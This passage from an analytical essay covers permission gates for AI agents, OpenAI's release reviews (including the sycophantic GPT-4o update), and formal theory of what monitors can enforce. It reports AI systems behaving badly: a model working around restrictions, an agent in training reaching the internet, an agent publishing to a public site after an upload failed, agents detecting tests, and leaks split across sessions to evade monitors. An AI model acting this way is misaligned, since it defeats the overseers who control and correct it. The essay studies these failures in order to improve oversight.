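Several of these cases can fairly be described as failures of least privilege, in which a person or program had more access than the job required. The engineer who used Kiro had broader permissions than expected, the person who wanted to see the bills did not need to be an administrator, and the compiler needed one file but could write to a whole directory. Narrow scopes also limit the damage from mistakes that nobody predicted. With AC4A, an agent that has permission only to search for flights cannot buy one, however it interprets the user's request.

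Hardy's compiler is a good test of the objection because its job is so simple. Suppose Tymshare had followed the principle strictly and licensed the compiler to write only to the statistics file. The bills would have been safe, but a customer could still have named the statistics file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics. Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. A narrower license would not have helped, because the compiler needed access to that file to do its job.

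Sharma and Grossman describe the same limit in their system. A user may grant write permission for a date so that an agent can change one event, and the agent may later use that permission to delete a different event on the same date. The user could narrow the permission to exclude deletions, then to cover only the one event, and then to allow only a single use. Each restriction would rule out some mistakes, but the agent could still move the right event to the wrong hour. To prevent that, the permission would have to specify the new hour, but then the user would be making the decision they wanted the agent to make.

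For each action, the table gives a case where it is right, a case where it is wrong, and what a narrower scope could do.

| Permitted action | Right | Wrong | What a narrower scope could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a calendar event | The user asked to cancel it | The user asked the agent to find room for a meeting | Block deletions, including those the user wants |
| Publish a report on a public site | The team is releasing it | An upload to an internal drive failed | Block public sites, if the team never publishes there |
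| Stop a process | It has frozen | It is training a model | Limit how many processes an agent can stop |
| Grant an administrator role | The recipient will run the account | The recipient only needs to see the bills | Stop the agent from granting such roles at all |
| Delete and recreate an environment | It is a broken test copy | Customers are using it | Allow this only outside production |

Narrower scopes work best in the last row, because a test copy and production are different resources. In the first row, the event, account and action can all be identical, and only the user's request differs.

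Least privilege measures privileges against "the job", but permission records don't describe the job, so a person has to compare the two. If the role in the Kiro outage was broader than the work required, it is accurate to call the outage a failure of least privilege, but that means a person misjudged what the role should allow. AC4A enforces the permissions it receives. Sharma and Grossman assume those permissions are right and leave open what good permissions would be. Their demonstrations show that AC4A blocks the requests it should, but they triggered those requests themselves, so the results cannot show how many real mistakes narrower permissions would prevent.

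AC4A can also use a language model to infer permissions from the task. In the most permissive mode, the system grants whatever the model infers, and the agent retries the blocked action until it succeeds. G then grows until it contains N, so the check only delays blocked actions. Sharma and Grossman consider this mode insecure and suitable only for experiments or cases where a log is enough. In a safer mode, the user must confirm each inferred permission, which brings back the permission prompt.

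## Release reviews that an AI model passed despite a fault

Unlike a permission check, which reads only a few fields in a record, the people who review an AI model before its release can consider why it acts as it does. They can study the test results, talk to the model and ask what the tests leave out. But OpenAI has released models with faults that its reviews missed, and in the best-documented case some reviewers had sensed that something was wrong.

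### How a laboratory decides to release a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT's models at the time. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to measure a new model's personality and its skill at tasks such as mathematics and coding. Safety evaluations mainly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and a failure could block the launch. Internal experts also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". If the model still looked promising, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users and examined their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the model.

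Models that may be dangerously capable go through a further review under the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the use of AI to speed up AI research. For each area OpenAI defines the High and Critical thresholds in words. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The review then runs as follows:

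1. Automated evaluations compare the model with scores that OpenAI has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold.
2. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study, such as tests by human experts.
3. For a model over a threshold, a Safeguards Report sets out the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk.
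4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, decides.

Only the decision in step 5 permits a launch. The leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, although the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's advisory group can only recommend against a launch, whereas GitHub can block a merge until a second account approves it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, warns that OpenAI's nonprofit parent may lack the staff and access it needs for oversight, but acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

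Other laboratories use similar elements, which require someone to decide what is acceptable or insufficient. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes plans from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, a corporate body such as the AGI Safety Council reviews and approves the response. Anthropic's plan calls for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases go to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are insufficient.

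### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable to the user. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the scoring. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main scoring signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users' clicks probably contributed, since people sometimes favor answers that agree with them.

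| Evidence before launch | What it covered | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Skills, usefulness and some behavior, but not sycophancy | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported result that blocked the launch |
| Expert testing | How the model behaved in conversation | Concern about its tone and style, and a feeling among some testers that it was slightly off |
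| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, and its A/B tests counted such clicks among other measures, so a model that had learned to please people would get good results. For example, users may well like an answer that endorses their anger.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But this work was not yet part of the release process, so no evaluation tracked sycophancy. The expert testers did not name it either, though those who disliked the model's tone may have noticed a symptom without recognizing the fault.

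Some testers had raised what OpenAI called "subjective flags" about an update that did well in evaluations and a user trial. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back because of them. It launched the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The rollback ended the behavior but could not undo anything users had done on the model's advice.

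The release met the gate's requirements but defeated its purpose. The model went through the usual review and the people responsible approved it, so nobody bypassed a step. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so preventing it was plainly part of the gate's purpose. The permit gate at Zabriskie could test only what Meiklejohn had programmed it to test, whereas OpenAI's decision-makers could have refused the release for any reason. They had a relevant warning but gave more weight to the numbers.

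The decision to release the update looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. OpenAI does not report how many testers were uneasy, how strongly they felt or how often testers had said the same about updates that turned out well. If a tester calls almost every new model slightly off, saying so again is weak evidence against any one of them.

### Blocking a launch without a failing score

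After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. These cover the known fault, but the next one may be something nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI therefore also committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics such as A/B tests look good. It would formally treat hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behavior for each launch. For some launches, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try the model early and comment on it.

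The commitment does not specify how many uneasy testers it takes to stop a launch, and any number would cause problems. If one were enough, a single tester who disliked the new style could hold up a useful update, and testers might learn to keep quiet. Requiring a majority might not have stopped the April update.

Without a numerical threshold, outsiders cannot tell from a launch alone whether OpenAI kept its promise. Managers who weigh the testers' doubts and launch anyway have followed the process, and OpenAI's managers did much the same in April 2025. A model that OpenAI held back despite good scores would be better evidence. An episode in 2026 comes close, although the warning came from internal use after the tests.

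### A fault that appeared only in long runs

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave limited access to it inside the company and monitored its use. The model sometimes worked around restrictions that kept it from its goal. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured this behavior, and the company paused access.

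Persistence made the model useful but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, while this one often kept trying, a difference a short test may miss. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long runs. Each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result nobody would have approved, as when an agent stays under a spending limit by making many small purchases.

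OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole run instead of single actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. This guards against false alarms, but the final check again depends on a person answering a prompt, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when prompted.

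To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones of low severity. It gave no figures and acknowledged that a replay does not always provoke the same behavior. It then restored limited access, and in July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

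OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior, so developers must combine tests with limited, monitored use. For unforeseen faults, this is a better safeguard than a longer list of tests because people can notice behavior they did not predict, though only after it has happened. In one internal trial, some of the model's work reached the public, and outside researchers had already built on it by the time OpenAI tried to withdraw it. Nothing suggests that this did any harm, but it could not be undone.

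### Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

Testing also gives an incomplete picture of what a model can do. Testers may not find the best way to use it, so OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound. A high score on some evaluations is also inconclusive. According to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, these evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has.

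The thresholds leave room for disagreement. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Testers can count the systems that a model broke into, but someone still has to decide how many are "many" and whether the test systems were as well protected as real ones.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applied its strictest security rules to work with the model. By 18 August it had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI announced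 that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI acted before it had proof. When it cannot rule out that a model is over a threshold, it treats the model as over it, even without direct evidence. This practice suits a gate meant to prevent disasters, because missing evidence then counts in favor of more safeguards. Somebody must still judge when the evidence is good enough to rule the danger out.

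Crossing a threshold also does not settle whether OpenAI may release the model. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That version contained no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. In August 2026 the company said it needed a broader approach that extended beyond the current framework. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it released the model two days later with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI had been preparing these protections for weeks, so the speed of the release is not evidence that they were poor. But OpenAI itself decided which safeguards were sufficient, because the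 threshold determined only that it needed stronger ones.

OpenAI may also adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. An outsider can check whether OpenAI announced the change, but the conclusion about risk is another judgment.

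### Whether internal use counts as deployment

A company that carefully applies its thresholds to every release can still miss a dangerous model that only its own staff use. OpenAI's documents differ in how they treat such internal use.

| Document | Treatment of internal use |
|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Covers significant agents used only internally if they substantially extend the frontier of capability |
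| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Covers internal use "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight |
| *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026 | Makes internal deployment a separate stage, with a safety review before it |

Under the 2025 framework, the required safeguards also depend on the type of risk. A model rated High for biology needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs those too, plus safeguards against its own misaligned behavior before "large-scale" internal deployment. The difference is reasonable, since a company may trust its employees not to build weapons but cannot assume that a model will stay within the limits of its network. Someone still has to decide what counts as large-scale, and when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

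The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞. A gate before public release would never have applied to it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes more generally that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

OpenAI's November document draws the line where a model leaves its isolated research environment, a step it calls a large change in risk. But research can involve intensive use. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Isolation can also fail. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes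 later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

A month earlier, OpenAI had set a stricter expectation for its most serious alerts, that staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert belonged to that class, the response fell well short. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI wrote in its November document that a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

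Anthropic has adopted a simpler gate on one kind of internal use. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at improving future models (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). The delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately helping to build the next one, which is one of Amodei's aims. He also wants to give human researchers more time to study the model, but the delay cannot ensure that they study it closely.

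### Safety cases and the risk of paperwork

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the score-based training that shaped GPT-4o. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share such arguments. OpenAI admits that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models gain unexpected abilities as they become more capable.

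The stages in OpenAI's November document fit this approach because the argument for safety changes at each one. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, since it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach important systems, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, along with continued monitoring and classifiers that block dangerous requests. A reviewer then has to ask for new evidence, because good results from the research stage may no longer show that the model is safe.

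A safety case might have exposed the gap in the GPT-4o review. To argue that the update followed the Model Spec, someone would have had to list the behaviors the Spec covers and give evidence for each, and they would have had none for sycophancy. Good scores alone do not reveal such a gap. But OpenAI's decision-makers launched the update despite knowing about the testers' unease, and they could have done the same if a safety case had recorded it.

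Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects safety cases to fail more broadly. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he criticizes a scheme under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. He objects that blocking dangerous deployments does not address other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research, and may come too late. OpenAI's September proposal partly answers these objections because it applies during training, but a safety argument about one model would still not stop a thief from using stolen research to build another.

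Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He argues that reviewers will therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and that companies carrying on dangerously would get a "stamp of approval". Westover offers no record of failed AI safety cases to support this prediction. But it probably applies even more strongly to OpenAI, where the leadership makes the final decision, because he is criticizing a scheme in which outsiders can stop the company.

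In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. It found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. One accident cannot show how often safety cases fail, and Haddon-Cave wanted to make them shorter and clearer, not to abolish them. But the accident does show that when a safety case is long, readers can fail to notice that nobody examined the danger.

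Independent review is the obvious remedy because outsiders who gain nothing from a launch have more reason to look for holes in an argument, but they can also approve work without checking it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off the work without reading the manufacturer's reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If the assessors publish their methods and evidence along with their conclusions, other people can at least check what they examined.

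## Gating purposes that can be written as formal rules

Outside assessors have to weigh a safety case because nobody has yet written a rule that separates safe models from dangerous ones. Many gating purposes are easier to state exactly, such as shipping only the approved version or keeping an agent from spending more than $200. Computer scientists have worked out which rules of this kind a machine can enforce and which no program can.

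### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, and so does a repository server that refuses a merge. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far and the one about to happen, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

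Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In formal security, a safety property is a rule whose violation always occurs at a definite step of a run. His argument combines three limits. The monitor must evaluate each run on its own, because it has no access to other runs. It must stop a run that currently breaks the rule, even if later steps might correct the violation, because the program could halt before taking them. Any rejection must come after a finite number of steps.

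In symbols, let σ be a run, σ[..i] its first i steps and G the set of runs that obey the rule. G is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ G

where τ stands for any continuation. In words, every run that breaks the rule has a beginning that no later steps can repair.

The rule that reviewers must approve a version before anyone merges it meets this definition. Merging an unapproved version violates the rule, and a late approval, such as reviewers gave to some changes at Bashi AI, cannot undo the violation. To enforce the rule, a server only has to track which of two states a pull request is in.

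| Current state | Someone pushes a new commit | Another account approves | Someone tries to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved | Stays not approved | Becomes approved | Server refuses |
| Approved | Becomes not approved | Stays approved | Server merges |

Schneider calls a machine like this a security automaton. One of his examples also has two states and forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file.

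A rule that every change must eventually be reviewed is not a safety property, because no step ever breaks it for good. A change that has waited a month may still be reviewed tomorrow. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Likewise, a gate can hold a change until somebody reviews it, but it cannot make anyone review it.

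Adding a deadline to a requirement that something eventually happen turns it into a safety property but doesn't make it enforceable. If a security fix must be live within 24 hours, the violation occurs at a definite moment, but no server can keep the deadline from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to separate the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. Other researchers showed that a monitor can enforce somewhat more if it can suppress single steps and insert others, instead of only halting the program. For example, it could hold back a payment until the goods have shipped.

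Monitors running side by side enforce all their safety properties together, so a team can add a test requirement to an approval requirement without redesigning either. A monitor with a stricter rule also enforces any looser one, but it may block harmless runs. In the extreme case, a gate that never opens satisfies every rule about what may pass through it. But a gate's owners also want good changes to go live, and a monitor cannot guarantee that.

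Enforcement also requires that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with it. Agent sessions could tamper with Bashi AI's gate by editing the protection settings. Observing every step is difficult because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. Schneider points out that a rule against sending works only if its author has found them all. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, for example, Claude used a public code-sharing site instead.

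### Rules that compare several runs

Some agents in ImpossibleBench wrote programs that recognized a test and behaved differently during it. A team might want a rule that the same input must produce the same output whether or not the run is a test. No single run can break this rule by itself. A program that returns 4 during a test follows the rule as long as it also returns 4 to customers for the same input.

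Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a general account of such rules. An ordinary rule P is a set of permitted runs. If T is the set of all runs that a system can produce, the system obeys P when T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of permitted systems, and the system obeys it when T ∈ H, so the verdict can depend on how the runs relate to each other. The rule about tests becomes

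∀t, t′ ∈ T: input(t) = input(t′) ⇒ output(t) = output(t′)

where the input leaves out any sign of whether the run is a test.

Confidentiality has the same structure. Under noninterference, one of Clarkson and Schneider's main examples, the commands of users with high clearance must not affect what users with low clearance observe. If an agent is allowed to read internal reports and post on a public site, a post leaks a report when the agent would have posted something different had the report's contents been different. A monitor can't check this because it observes only the post that the agent actually wrote. It can instead enforce a stricter safety property, such as no posting after reading, but this also blocks posts unrelated to the report.

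Averages over all runs are hyperproperties too. Suppose a laboratory wants a model to flatter users in fewer than 1% of conversations. No finite number of flattering conversations breaks that rule, because enough honest ones could still bring the rate below 1%. Clarkson and Schneider make this point about the average response time of a computer service. An evaluation before release can therefore only estimate the rate from a sample.

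Other hyperproperties are easier to handle because a fixed number of runs is enough to expose any violation. Clarkson and Schneider call such a rule k-safety, where k is the number of runs. They proved that a k-safety rule K for one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property K′ of k copies of that system running side by side:

T ⊨ K ⇔ Tᵏ ⊨ K′

Here Tᵏ is the set of combined runs of the k copies, and ⊨ means "obeys". The rule about tests needs two copies. A CI job could run a program twice on the same input, make one run look like production, and fail the change if the outputs differ. This would expose a program that recognizes the test, provided it can't tell that the production-like run is also a test. But matching outputs don't show how the program behaves on untested inputs, and the job would wrongly fail a program whose output is supposed to depend on chance or the time of day.

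Clarkson and Schneider also consider a secret split into k shares, all of which a thief would need. The system must never reveal all the shares, even one at a time in separate runs. An agent that posted one piece of a password per session would get past a monitor that keeps no record of earlier sessions. A monitor that keeps its history across sessions can treat them as one long run and block the last piece.

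### Whether a permission can spread

A monitor can refuse an approval from an account that lacks approval rights. The gate's owner may also want to know whether an agent's account could ever acquire those rights, given who can grant what to whom. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every permission system.

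They represented permissions as a table A with a row for each account and a column for each resource. The cell A[s, o] holds the rights that account s has over resource o. Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes accounts and resources. A right r leaks if some sequence of commands

A₀ → A₁ → … → Aₙ

puts r into a cell that did not hold it before. The question is whether any such sequence exists from the starting table A₀.

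Commands can create accounts and resources without limit, so the table can grow large enough to imitate any computer program in such a way that r leaks only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could also predict whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Suppose a company lets team leads add members to their teams, lets members create accounts for agents, and gives each agent some of its creator's rights. An engineer can prove that an agent could end up approving its own changes by trying sequences of grants until one allows it. Failing to find one after a million attempts doesn't rule this out, because a longer sequence might still work.

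The answer is easier to get in simpler systems. If nobody can create accounts or resources, only finitely many tables are possible, and a computer can search them all. With three accounts, two resources and four kinds of right, the table has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible tables. Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system in which the time needed to answer grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to Computer Security's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*. A company that wants a definite answer can therefore keep its rules for granting permissions simple, for example by letting only two named people grant approval rights.

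The theorem also doesn't stop a gate from refusing a bad grant when somebody attempts it. The rule that no agent's account may receive approval rights is a safety property, and a monitor with a correct list of the agents' accounts can enforce it at the moment of the grant. But for permission systems in general, nobody can prove beforehand that the other rules make this monitor unnecessary.

### Common gate conditions

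Most conditions that teams use in practice are safety properties. For each one, the table lists the information a monitor must store and a related purpose that the condition does not guarantee.

| Gate condition | What the monitor keeps | Related purpose left open |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass before the merge | The order of events | The tests cover what the change affects |
| The approval applies to the exact revision | An identifier for the approved revision | The approver examined that revision |
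| Two distinct keys sign the release | The keys used so far | Two people decided on the release |
| Nothing goes to a forbidden destination | A list of destinations, and every route out | No confidential information gets out |
| Total spending stays within $200 | A running total | The purchases are worth the money |

Manji's core gate property combines the first two conditions, so it is also a safety property.

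The spending limit shows how much depends on which rule somebody chooses to write. If cᵢ is the cost of purchase i, a limit on each purchase requires only cᵢ ≤ 200, however many purchases the agent makes. A limit on the total requires

c₁ + c₂ + … + cᵢ ≤ 200

after every purchase. A monitor can enforce either rule perfectly, and needs to store only one number for the stricter one.

Rules about forbidden destinations are the hardest to get right. A monitor can compare an address with a list, but the purpose of the list is usually confidentiality, which is a hyperproperty. An agent can send confidential facts to a permitted destination that later publishes them.

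### Choosing an action in order to achieve a purpose

None of these conditions depends on why somebody acts. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) treats this question formally. It addresses rules such as those in US health privacy law, which lets hospital staff use a patient's records only for certain purposes, including treatment.

On this account, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. The action need not succeed or be the only option. A doctor who orders a test to reach a diagnosis orders it for treatment, even if the test finds nothing or another specialist might have done as well. But the action must contribute to the plan. If the doctor could reach the diagnosis without the test, the test is redundant and not for treatment.

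Tschantz and colleagues model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It has five parts:

(Q, A, t, r, γ)

Q is the set of situations that can arise and A the set of actions. For a situation q and an action a, t(q, a) gives the probability of each situation that may follow, and r(q, a) is a reward that measures how well the action serves the purpose. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A plan π names an action for every situation, and its value starting from q is

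V(π, q) = r(q, π(q)) + γ Σ t(q, π(q))(q′) · V(π, q′)

where the sum runs over the situations q′ that may come next. Someone who acts only for the purpose follows a plan with the highest value and leaves out redundant actions.

In their example, a hospital doctor takes an X-ray and can send it for further analysis to a private practice that he owns. With probability 0.9 the X-ray is clear and he can make a diagnosis at once. Otherwise he needs the practice's analysis, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12 for treatment, and a referral earns a reward of 9 for profit. Tschantz and colleagues leave γ open. With γ = 0.9, his options once he has the X-ray have these values:

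| X-ray | Option | Value for treatment | Value for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose at once | 12 | 0 |
| Clear | Refer, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 9 |
| Unclear | Refer, then diagnose if the analysis succeeds | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | 9 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 | 0 |

A doctor who plans only for treatment refers the unclear X-rays and diagnoses the clear ones himself. If the log shows that he referred a clear one, an auditor can conclude that he broke the rule. But referring an unclear one doesn't prove that he obeyed it, because a doctor who wanted the money would have done the same. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

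The general test compares L, the courses of action that could have produced the log, with B(p), the courses of action that someone planning for purpose p might follow. If L ∩ B(p) is empty, the actions were not for p alone. Otherwise, they may have been for p or for any other purpose whose plans overlap with L. Under a rule that forbids a purpose, such as personal profit, an empty overlap clears the doctor, and a non-empty one is inconclusive. Tschantz and colleagues advise auditors to focus on logs that fit a forbidden purpose and no permitted one.

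A log that omits relevant details makes L larger and violations harder for the auditor to detect. If the hospital recorded each referral but not whether the X-ray was clear, every referral would be consistent with treatment, and the auditor could not identify the unnecessary ones.

Given the numbers in Tschantz and colleagues' example, a doctor who wanted only profit would refer the clear X-rays too, which contradicts their statement that the honest doctor's plan is among the best plans for profit. Over 100 patients he would make 100 referrals, compared with about 10 for an honest doctor, so an auditor can learn more from many cases than from the single log. But a doctor content with less profit could copy the honest plan exactly, and an auditor could not detect him from any number of logs.

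For the same reason, an auditor who sees in a log that an agent read its user's calendar for June cannot tell whether the agent was looking for a free afternoon or for a time when the user's house would be empty. But if the agent also read July, which the task did not require, the auditor has grounds to object.

The method needs an accurate model of the situation, including the right probabilities and rewards. It also assumes that people plan perfectly, so an honest doctor who plans badly can look guilty. People also often have several purposes at once, a problem that Tschantz and colleagues leave unsolved. Their example is a traveler from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. He would drive to either one alone but has to fly to attend both. Each flight then seems to be for both events, although it would be odd to ask the lecture's hosts to pay for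 the flight to New York.

They conclude that the difficulty of proving a motive justifies rules against conflicts of interest. A hospital can forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion. Either rule is a safety property that restrains the profit motive without anyone having to detect it. However, some patients lose a useful referral or have to wait for one.

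*A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) defines a purpose as a workflow rather than a motive. In its example, a company helps students find jobs. An employee interviews the student, reads the student's academic record if the student agrees, and proposes suitable jobs. A different employee must carry out the job search. Reading the record counts as for job hunting if it happens at the right point in this sequence. A monitor can check that, but it would also accept an employee who read the record at the right point and copied it for a friend.

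De Masellis and colleagues also want the monitor to refuse any step that would make the workflow impossible to finish, for example because nobody eligible would remain for the job search. Checking for this is NP-hard even with a single separation-of-duties rule, so every known method can become impractically slow on large cases. The check is manageable for a small team, since there are only 27 ways to assign three people to three steps.

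### Binding an agent's permissions to a declared task

Several systems from 2026 apply the idea of a declared purpose to AI agents. Each compares an agent's actions with a stored description of what the agent is supposed to do. Depending on the system, the description covers a single request, an agent's standing job or the authority that one agent passes to another.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that creates a short-lived intent certificate for each request. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request calls for, the resources it names and limits on the effects. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate allows reading and summarizing, and the gateway between the agent and its tools hides the export tool, even if the agent's credentials cover it. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the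 gateway rejects an attempt to enter 2350. Only the user's own message can justify an action, so an instruction hidden in an attachment cannot add to what the certificate allows.

Zhu and Wang prove that a certificate can only narrow what the agent's existing permissions allow. For a request u and a set of permissions a, the set of tools that the agent can see satisfies

Visible(a, u) ⊆ Visible(a)

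and the same holds for the actions it can take. The proof is simple, because the gateway requires both the old permission and the certificate, and an additional requirement can only remove options. The guarantee holds even if a language model writes a nonsensical certificate. But a certificate that allowed everything the credentials allow would also satisfy it. To prove that the agent stays within the user's request, Zhu and Wang have to assume that the certificate is no broader than the request and that the gateway never underestimates an action's effects.

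Their tests support the distinction. On 176 artificial tasks, correct certificates cut a combined measure of unneeded high-risk tools and accepted unrequested actions from 100% to zero. No unsafe action took effect even without certificates, because the underlying system already held risky actions for review. In another 306 trials, language models interpreted the requests and chose the actions. Again no unsafe action took effect, but in 9% to 27% of the tasks with an attack or a mismatch, the gateway accepted an unrequested action as a draft. These drafts go to a human reviewer, who may not read them. Zhu and Wang wrote the tasks and the correct certificates themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would misread ordinary requests.

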